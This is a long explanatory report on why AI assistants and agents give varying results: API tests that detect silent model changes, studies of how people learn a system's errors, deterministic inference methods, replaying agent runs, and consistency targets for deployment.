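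A positive result shows that the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain, but not why they differ or whether the new replies are worse. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the service may have changed in a way that only other prompts would reveal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is supplying the model faithfully.

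Tests of this kind can also wrongly suggest that an honest provider has switched models. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's standing instructions can change the text enough to make the right model look like another. It instead compares which tools the models choose, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. This partial substitution adds individual replies that would be very unlikely from the advertised model, whereas ordinary settings such as temperature shift all the replies together. The 2025 routing bug at Anthropic also affected only some requests.

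Some APIs return the probabilities behind each token, which contain more information than the token itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because of the batch effects described earlier, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

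The researchers then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply to the researchers, and two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

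Token tracking can't distinguish a new model from new serving software, and it can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes replies shorter. It also works only where the API returns probabilities, which was true of 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that needs only the output tokens. It relies on near ties between possible outputs, where rounding errors can also change a reply. They send random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of these inputs produce the same answer every time, so when that happens, the model or its serving system has probably changed. The method costs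 about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely on output alone.

Legal terms can hinder such checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses against competing products that might cover it. Cost has also been an obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues mention that DailyBench, which ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

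None of these API tests would have detected the three changes to Claude Code, because Anthropic made them in the harness, not the API. Testing the product itself would have caught the March 26 bug only if the tester had left a session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback from inside the product and posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

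## How people form expectations of a system that varies

Few users test an assistant systematically. The bookkeeper bases her mental model of the agent on the Friday runs she has seen, the mistakes she happened to catch, and her sense of which jobs are easy. Most experiments on how people form such expectations used simpler systems than agents, but they show how random failure affects the way those expectations form.

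### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn when to overrule a machine. In its game, set on a factory line, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each object as defective. A worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

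In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned the same about those. She made one more mistake on a red one before she began overruling Marvin on all small circles. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first half of the game.

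Each version of the game had 25 workers. They earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Earnings also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider.

The researchers then made the errors partly random. The third column of this table follows from the payoffs.

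| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Average gain from accepting advice on other objects | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but with more distrust of correct advice |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly improved, staying near 50% correct |

Workers could cope when Marvin was sometimes right about the objects it usually got wrong. They had much more trouble when it also made occasional errors on other objects. A worker who has correctly worked out that Marvin gets small circles wrong, and then loses 16 cents on a large square, has good reason to doubt the pattern.

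The payoffs may explain part of this result. In the last version, even a worker who knew the pattern gained only 1 cent on average by accepting advice on the other objects, so someone who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost little. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which may have excluded some who tried to learn the pattern and failed. People in general may therefore learn less well than these results suggest.

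Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random because the system responds to something the person can't see. The invoice agent that skips sideways scans would look erratic to the bookkeeper. She could learn the pattern if someone told her about it, but no explanation would help her predict errors that were due to chance. An update to the system can also make what she has learned out of date. A separate study by the same group found that an update can hurt the team's performance even when it makes the system more accurate.

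### Guessing about untried tasks

The bookkeeper can't learn every limit from experience. If the agent reconciles invoices well, she may assume that it can also prepare a tax return. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured guesses of this kind. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks.

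For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the responses to predict when someone would revise an estimate. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Run-to-run variability makes this kind of learning less reliable. Two people may ask a model the same first question and form opposite expectations of it, because one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one.

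People's guesses can also fail because a model's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly answered a question about consumption and saving. Participants who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong.

A more capable model can therefore do worse on the tasks people choose to give it. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do arithmetic, as well as multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. After a few trials, a user correctly decides to give A only arithmetic, and A gets every problem right. The user decides that B is good at mathematics in general and gives it equal numbers of problems of all three kinds, and B gets a third of them wrong.

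To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, with the answers of eight models. Their score amounts to this:

score = (total belief on questions answered correctly + α × total doubt on questions answered wrongly) ÷ (number correct + α × number wrong)

Belief is the expected chance of a correct answer, from 0 to 1, and doubt is 1 minus belief. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. An α of 1 describes someone who would use the model for any question it seems at least 50 per cent likely to get right, and an α of 99 describes someone who would insist on 99 per cent. Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score when α was 1 (0.569) and the worst when α was 99 (0.379).

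When α is 99, the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it went on to get wrong. A model doesn't score higher for making fewer mistakes, because the formula divides by the total weight. GPT-4's mistakes were therefore slightly harder to foresee than those of the other models, but it could answer more questions overall, so the scores don't show that cautious users would have been better off with a weaker model. The differences were also small, since the best score at that setting was only 0.392.

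Those eight models are now of historical interest, but later work has found related habits. In laboratory experiments described in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on mathematics tasks was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its success, even after seeing many results. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decisions. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

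*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Technical knowledge may not be enough to correct such expectations. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that people also need to analyse how a system behaves. It found that players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities.

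None of these studies repeats the 79-task survey with current models. People probably still judge a machine as they would judge a person, but how much this misleads them now depends on how uneven the newer models' abilities are.

### Showing people several answers

A chat assistant usually shows one answer, so users don't see the variation. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when they see more than one answer. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three comprehension questions. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, while others named Germany and gave similar supporting details.

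People whose passages disagreed rated the AI as less capable. Their average comprehension scores were about the same as those of people whose passages agreed. But when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct and whether the first one was, disagreement was linked to better comprehension among people who read two passages. There was no such link among those who read three, some of whom seemed to go with the majority. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

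One of the comprehension questions asked about the country itself, so the score reflects whether people settled on the right answer as well as how carefully they read. The experiment gives some support for showing people two answers, but it used only one factual question and doesn't establish that two is the best number for other kinds of work.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a question. Each participant saw, in varying order, a single answer, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar passages marked in colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and how human the system seemed. The overall comparison found no statistically significant differences, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate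 effect.

In interviews, participants interpreted the variation in very different ways. One said a set of conflicting answers showed that the system had no idea what it was talking about. Another thought the differences made the system seem more knowledgeable. A third found the variation human, because a person asked ten times would also use different words. A participant who had seen ten answers to a logic puzzle asked, "Do I know what will happen the next time I use the system?" and replied, "Absolutely not."

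People also react to contradictions they come across in ordinary use. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, then checked the details over three more exchanges and reached the right answer.

In a follow-up experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses, giving the same answer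 as the model 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent overall.

### When agreement misleads

People who see disagreement between answers as a warning may take agreement as proof that an answer is right. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues said that after getting the same main answer every time, they wouldn't even check Google. Whether it is sensible to skip that check depends on why the answers agree.

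Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent whether an invoice has been paid, and it gives the right yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time. If each run is independently right 80 per cent of the time, two runs will both be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent. When they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94 per cent. But if the agent always gets the same fifth of the invoices wrong, two runs will always agree and still be right only 80 per cent of the time, so she would learn no more from ten matching answers than from one.

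The logic puzzle shows how a majority can be wrong. Keira, Clarissa and Olive come from different families, and the question is which of them has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she can't have one. The answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in hers and has a brother. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce ten GPT-4 answers as an example, and eight of them begin by naming Keira.

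A stronger agent can make this problem worse, because its remaining mistakes may be systematic. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the desktop tests were systematic, so rerunning a failed task would rarely have produced a correct result to compare with the first. A second run could still have been useful if it failed in a visibly different way.

In the Nobel experiment, people readily followed passages that agreed. Lee and colleagues report that 15 of 16 participants who had first named the right country switched to the wrong one after reading two or three passages that all gave the wrong answer. When the passages disagreed but most were wrong, 11 of 16 switched. However, all three people who started with the right answer and read a single wrong passage also switched, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition made the error more persuasive.

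Asking a chatbot again may also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Kim and colleagues had participants repeat their questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated itself. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

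### How constant reliability affects attention

People may pay less attention to a system that performs steadily. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to operate a flight simulation. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions, and they had to correct any malfunction the software missed.

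Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, which was 14 for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The software therefore missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both halves, which differed only in whether the number missed was steady.

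People with the variable software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant software caught far fewer. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven. When the researchers switched off the software's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

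Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a journal article covering two experiments and 40 people. The gap in failure detection between constant and variable software appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of software, so the effect seems to depend on having other work to do. The 1992 report suggests that people who use an unchanging system settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it.

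This seems to conflict with the factory game, in which random errors made people perform worse, but the two tasks required different things. People watching the gauges could see a malfunction as long as they kept looking, whereas workers in the factory game had to predict Marvin's errors because they couldn't see them until after they had chosen. Variation may therefore help people stay alert while making it harder for them to know where the errors will be. The bookkeeper has to keep checking the spreadsheet and also choose which lines to check, so she needs both alertness and prediction.

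Like the participants in the simulator, she has other work competing for her attention, so the finding could apply to her. But she reviews a finished spreadsheet, while the participants had ten seconds to catch each malfunction. The simulator software also missed between an eighth and nearly half of all malfunctions, which would be terrible for an office agent. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could be a problem even at 99 per cent reliability or above, but the experiment didn't test systems that reliable.

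If the effect carries over, her checking could decline as the agent becomes more consistent, so she may need a checking routine that doesn't depend on her feeling suspicious. The effect is still a poor reason to prefer an erratic agent, because she would have to work harder to catch errors that a steadier one might avoid.

### From chat answers to agents

Students who use ChatGPT often notice when an answer is wrong or contradictory, according to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026). They respond with frustration or try to fix the problem with another message. In some exchanges the paper quotes, ChatGPT then apologised and gave a different answer. Someone who has seen this may reasonably conclude that pushing back works, although the new answer isn't necessarily better.

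Chance can reinforce users' habits in wording requests. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a certain task, however the user words the request. A hundred people whose first run failed add "work very carefully" and try again. About 80 of them will succeed and may credit the phrase, even though the original request would have worked just as often. Since some changes in wording do affect results, users can't dismiss the possibility that the phrase helped. To find out, they would have to run both versions many times, which few people will do when they are trying to finish a job.

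This example shows how a superstition about prompts could arise, but not how common such superstitions are. There is little evidence on people who work with agents. The experiments above used chat answers, a simulated adviser, simple games and a flight simulator. They didn't measure how often people rerun an agent's work, keep using a phrase that once seemed to help, or open the files behind a summary. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) says that even for AI systems in general, little earlier research had compared how different patterns of error affect the people who work with them.

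Habits from using chatbots may not transfer well to agents. Asking a chatbot the same question again takes seconds, and the user can compare the two answers side by side. Rerunning an agent may take an hour and cost money, and the second run may start from files that the first one changed, so the user has to restore the original files first to make a fair comparison.

Agents can also give people much less feedback. In the factory game, workers saw the result of every decision immediately. The bookkeeper finds out about a mistake only if she checks that line or a supplier complains, perhaps months later. She is also least likely to check the kinds of invoice she believes the agent handles well. If she is wrong about one kind, she may keep trusting the agent with those invoices for a long time, because she rarely sees its mistakes.

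## Deterministic modes: making the same input give the same output

A deterministic mode removes the variation between runs that can make an assistant hard to learn. Model providers have offered partial versions since 2023, and people who run models on their own servers can now use stronger ones.

### Seeds, fingerprints and lost controls

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting developers set the seed for sampling. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), this would give them "(mostly) consistent" outputs. Each reply also included a system fingerprint, a code identifying the combination of weights, servers and settings that produced it. OpenAI expected to change its server set-up perhaps a few times a year, and developers would be able to tell from a new fingerprint when it had.

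In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two were identical. One of the others opened differently, and two differed only in the last sentence. OpenAI compared these with replies produced without a seed at a temperature of 0.7, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the seed itself helped.

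A seed fixes the random number, but rounding errors can still shift the probabilities slightly. In the earlier example, a number below about 0.67 selected "have" and a slightly higher one selected "are". If the number falls very close to that boundary, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the word. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more. In its example, GPT-4o began a story three times with the same seed. The first two versions matched, but the third differed in its third sentence.

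By late 2026, developers had fewer of these controls. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed as deprecated, which means developers should stop relying on it. A user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company's newer Responses API has no seed setting.

Anthropic has removed sampling controls from its newer models. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, a request that changes the temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) from its default returns an error. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, and says a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. It also warns of similar errors with Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

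Developers who reach Opus 4.7 through the gateway OpenRouter don't even get an error to warn them that the settings no longer work, because OpenRouter accepts the settings and ignores them.

Google and Cohere, a company that sells models to businesses, still document both seeds and temperature. Cohere makes the strongest promise of repeatable output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes outputs at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and notes that the available settings vary by model.

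| Provider | Controls | What the provider says about repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seed (deprecated), and temperature on some models | Best effort, no guarantee |
| Anthropic | No sampling controls on Opus 4.7 and later models | Temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs |
| Google Cloud | Seed and temperature, depending on the model | Best effort, no guarantee |
| Cohere | Seed and temperature | The same seed gives the same tokens in consecutive requests, but an update may change them |

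Cohere also states that a temperature of zero always gives the same output. It doesn't explain how its servers avoid rounding differences, so a developer who depends on that promise should test it.

Some providers do guarantee an output's format. With OpenAI's Structured Outputs, a developer supplies a list of fields and their types, and the reply has to match it. This would stop the bookkeeper's "Amount due" column from turning into "Balance" one week, though the amounts in the column could still vary.

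### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Even with sampling turned off, rounding errors that depend on which other requests a server is processing still change a small share of results. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. In *BLOCKLOCK*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to call a function, as an agent does when it uses a tool. Changing only the other requests in the batch changed two of the calls.

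Server software can remove this effect through batch invariance, which means that the numbers computed for a request don't depend on the rest of the batch. Standard software uses the batch size to decide whether to split a sum between processor cores, while batch-invariant software always uses the same method. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORUN* that always splitting adds unnecessary work in large batches, while never splitting leaves cores idle in small ones.

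A language model adds up long lists in three main operations, and the software has to fix the order in each.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token to keep them in a manageable range. To find the scale, the software adds up the squares of those numbers. It can keep the order of addition fixed by having one core process all of a token's numbers, however many tokens are in the batch.

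Matrix multiplication combines a token's numbers with the model's weights and adds up the products. In a batch-invariant version, the software always divides this work into blocks of the same size and never splits one sum between cores. This can slow the computation. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), standard software peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and a batch-invariant version at 194 trillion. The batch-invariant version was slower partly because it didn't use some newer features of the processor.

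Attention combines information from the earlier tokens in the text. The software can divide those tokens into pieces of a fixed length, such as 256 tokens, so that the boundaries don't move when the batch changes. It must also give the same result whether tokens are processed together, as servers do with a prompt, or one at a time, as they do when generating a reply. Xin and colleagues point out that a 100-token prompt followed by 50 generated tokens may be grouped differently from a 150-token prompt. This can matter in a chat, where each reply becomes part of the next input.

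If a model is spread over several graphics processors, the server also has to combine their partial results in a fixed order.

A single request for determinism can slow down the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on a server, which generated 931 tokens per second in standard mode. When one request required determinism, the server had to run the whole batch through the batch-invariant software, and the speed fell by 56 per cent, to about 415 tokens per second.

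### Faster ways to get the same result

Four systems published in 2026 try to avoid most of this slowdown. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the fast standard software, then checks them by recomputing blocks of 32 to 64 tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the recomputed tokens match the originals, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there.

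Checking tokens takes much less time than generating them, because the server can process a block of known tokens all at once. More than half of the requests in the reported tests needed no corrections. Requests that don't require determinism skip the check, so the overhead depends on how many users ask for determinism.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the replies in a batch with a fixed number of places, filling any empty places with dummy requests. Most standard software gives a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size, so CoRun can still use it for most operations. CoRun also attaches the random-number algorithm's state to the request rather than to its place in the batch, which makes seeded sampling repeatable too.

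BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, fixes the dimensions of the batch but still processes prompts from different requests together. Its main version groups prompts by length, then pads them so that each request occupies a row of fixed width. A protected request keeps its row and its position within that row, so other people's requests can change without affecting its result. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the batch size.

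They also found an exception to the rule that identical batches give identical results. On one type of graphics processor, the default attention software gave different outputs when the same prompt ran repeatedly, alone in its batch. The variation stopped when they switched that software off.

Detent, from Xin and colleagues, instead keeps the server's choice of kernels and their settings constant. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, and many fast ones are already batch-invariant. Results still vary because the server changes kernels or their settings as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control these choices and holds them constant. For the attention software in one large model, it had to fix only three values.

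| Method | Reported speed or delay | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step | 19.4 for standard software and 88.4 for batch-invariant software |
| BlockLock, main version | 0.5 to 0.8% more delay | Standard batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning toolkit |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the delay per output token | Standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used server programs |
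| Existing deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the delay per output token | The same standard versions |

These figures can't be used as a ranking, because the tests used different models, hardware and traffic. For example, the CoRun figures imply a delay about 1.7 times the standard one, but a similar system that Qi and colleagues built for comparison took more than three times as long as ordinary shared batches. A system that reserves 256 places wastes much of its work if only a few people are using it.

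Detent's figures also depend on tuning the settings for each level of load. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, it could take 4.17 times as long. Retuning can change the outputs, so an operator who wants lasting repeatability has to keep the settings fixed.

### What a deterministic mode has to cover

Besides the size of its batch, a server can vary whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses saved calculations from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole system. If two runs have the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state for the random numbers, the server must compute exactly the same token scores at every position both runs reach.

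They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations passed every comparison. With the smaller Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. The table shows the share of comparisons in which Gemma's scores matched when both server programs used the same attention software, FlashAttention 3.

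| Server mode | Different batches | Prompt processed in different pieces | Token read in a prompt or generated | Saved calculations reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 24% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 65% | 0% | 1% | 79% |
| SGLang, standard | 27% | 47% | 1% | 14% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 70% | 78% | 1% | 71% |

The table compares exact scores, and most tiny differences in score don't change the chosen token, so a reader would see different text less often than the table suggests. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since a mode may suit its intended use without meeting their definition. But an operator who switches on a "deterministic" mode still has to check what it covers for a particular model and set-up.

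Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has computer-checked proofs that scheduling and saved calculations don't affect the scores, although the proofs assume that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones.

All of these methods run on the server, so the bookkeeper can't switch them on for an agent that someone else hosts. Gond and colleagues suggest that the overhead may be why operators use deterministic generation mostly for debugging and verification.

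### Whether determinism gives foresight

Determinism makes past behaviour easier to investigate. If an auditor asks why the agent flagged an invoice, a developer who has saved the full input and kept the same system can reproduce the run and examine each step. The developer can also change one instruction and know that any difference in the output comes from that change.

Determinism would also help the bookkeeper detect a silent change. She could rerun an old folder once, instead of the dozens of times per version that a varying system would require. If she kept the hidden context the same, including the date, a different spreadsheet would show that something had changed. She still wouldn't know whether the new version was worse, and an unchanged spreadsheet wouldn't rule out changes that affect other folders.

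None of this helps her predict what the agent will do with a folder it hasn't seen. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of handling any folder correctly, and the provider then fixes the seed and the order of addition. Each folder now gives the same result every time, a success for about nine in ten and a failure for the rest. Her chance of a good result on a new folder is still 90 per cent.

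The drawback is that rerunning a failed folder, which would usually have worked before the change, will now fail every time unless she changes the request. Even changing a comma creates a new input, and determinism doesn't guarantee that its output will match the old one. The seed determines which folders fail, so the failures are repeatable but follow no pattern she could learn.

A system can give the same output every time and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism while computing the wrong scores, and OpenAI said in 2023 that a seed doesn't guarantee the quality of an output.

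The best reply to this argument is that some work does repeat exactly. Suppose a scheduled job crashes after the agent has worked out which invoices to pay, and the scheduler restarts it on the same folder. If the second run produces a different list, the company may pay some suppliers twice and miss others. A deterministic agent would produce the same list, as long as its tools also gave the same results.

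Determinism also matters in regulated decisions. A lender that refuses an application on Monday and approves the identical application on Tuesday will struggle to defend either decision. An outside examiner who can rerun the model and get the same refusal doesn't have to rely only on the lender's records. But applications from two people with the same finances and different names are different inputs, so determinism doesn't ensure that the lender treats both people alike.

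When the same input recurs exactly, it is often easier for the harness to save the first output and return it again than to make the model deterministic. The restarted payment job could read the saved list. A deterministic model is most useful when someone needs to verify that the saved output came from the stated model and input.

### Replaying an agent's run

Even with a deterministic model, an agent's runs can differ because its tools can return different results. A harness can make a run repeatable by saving the original input, including the standing instructions and the date, along with every tool call and its result. To replay the run, the harness gives the model the saved input and returns the recorded result for each tool call instead of running the tool.

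A replay therefore lets a developer investigate a bad run without resending an email or repeating a payment. It can also help test an update. If the bookkeeper has recordings of ten difficult Fridays, a developer can see how a new version of the agent handles the same files and search results.

The recording works only while the model makes the same tool calls. Suppose it searched the bank export for "Harlow" in the original run but searches for "1,200" in the replay. The harness has no saved result for that search, so it must stop, make one up, or search the real export, which may have changed. Fixing the tool results doesn't prevent this. Yagubyan found that agents took different steps even when the tools always gave the same output for the same input. A deterministic model would repeat the recorded calls, but when the replay tests new instructions, the calls will often differ.

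Recent models limit replay further. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's recorded reasoning is tied to everything before it in the conversation, so the API may reject a request if a developer edits the original instructions and sends back the old reasoning. With Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says, the API drops recorded reasoning that comes from an unlinked account, and the request still succeeds. An outside auditor's replay could therefore differ from the original because the model lacked its earlier reasoning.

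A replay also goes out of date as soon as the relevant facts change. If a supplier's payment arrived on Saturday, a replay of Friday's run will still flag the invoice as unpaid. An auditor needs to see that result, but it's useless for deciding which invoices to pay on Monday.

### Having the agent write a program

For a recurring job, the agent can write a program once. The bookkeeper asks it for a script that reads the invoices and the bank export, matches them by supplier, amount and date, and lists any left unmatched. A colleague who can read code reviews the script, and she tests it on old folders where she already knows the right answers. Then a scheduler runs the same script every Friday without calling the model.

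This gives her more foresight than a deterministic model does, because someone can read the script's rules before it runs. As in Cui and Alexander's experiment, the agent may decide either way on questions the request left open, such as whether to accept a two-pence difference. But once the reviewer has found the relevant line and chosen a rule, she knows how the script will treat such invoices next Friday.

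Ordinary code also costs little to rerun and gives the same results each time, provided the input files, date and software stay the same. But she will probably still need the agent, or a person, to read scanned invoices and interpret notes such as "part payment, rest next month". If a model extracts the amounts before the script compares them, the model's mistakes will reach the final spreadsheet.

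In October 2026, Anthropic began letting its hosted agents write workflows, which are programs that run many agents in phases and combine their results. A workflow can set the order of the phases, but the agents inside it can still vary. The agent may also write a new workflow for each job, so the bookkeeper can anticipate what it will do as well as with a fixed program only if someone reviews one workflow and keeps using it.

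A fixed script can't adapt to change. If the bank renames the "Reference" column, an agent might recognise the new name and carry on, while the script crashes. A crash is at least easy to notice. If the bank instead starts listing refunds as positive amounts, the script may match them as payments for weeks without any sign of trouble.

The reviewer can reduce this risk by adding checks that stop the script when a column is missing, a total doesn't balance or an unfamiliar currency appears. The script can then pass the unusual invoices to the agent and list them separately in the spreadsheet. The bookkeeper would know which lines came from the fixed rules and which from the agent, and could spend most of her half hour on the agent's lines.

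## Consistency targets: measuring, voting and training for stable results

A consistency target lets an assistant's wording vary but limits how much its results, steps or costs may differ between runs. It is less strict than a deterministic mode, which aims for identical output, but it can also cover reworded requests and new inputs, where determinism does not guarantee consistency.

### What a target could look like

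For the Friday reconciliation, a target might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | What must stay within bounds | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The agent flags the same invoices in at least 99 of 100 runs on the same folder | Wording of the covering note |
| Response to rewording | The flags stay the same for five ordinary versions of the request | Length and tone of the reply |
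| Steps | The agent never changes a file in the folder, and lists every file it could not open | Order in which it opens the files |
| Time and cost | The job takes under 20 minutes and costs under £2 in 95 of 100 runs | Number of searches |

A target should require consistency only in what matters to the user, because much of the variation in the details of an agent's actions is harmless, as Yagubyan found. Deciding what matters requires some knowledge of the job. The target also needs a separate requirement for accuracy, because an agent that never flagged anything would satisfy the first two rows.

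### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that chance is about 5 per cent. After n runs without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A year of Friday runs without a mistake would show only that the agent's failure rate is below about 6 per cent. It would take 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one of the 300 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

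An agent that meets the target can easily fail such a test. One that fails in 0.5 per cent of runs meets a 1 per cent target, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. To pass reliably, an agent has to fail much less often than the target allows.

The rule also works only if the runs are independent and the test folders resemble the ones the agent will get later. Three hundred runs on one folder are weak evidence of how the agent will handle another, and the count has to start again when the provider changes the product. The bookkeeper can't do this testing herself, but a provider or a large accounting firm could.

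### Thresholds before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues recommend using consistency scores to decide when an agent is ready for real work. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent out of a sandboxed trial, much as aircraft systems need certification before entering service. The requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy, since people check less of a more autonomous agent's work.

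For costs, they propose a score that starts from the standard deviation of each resource, such as time or money, divided by its mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean)

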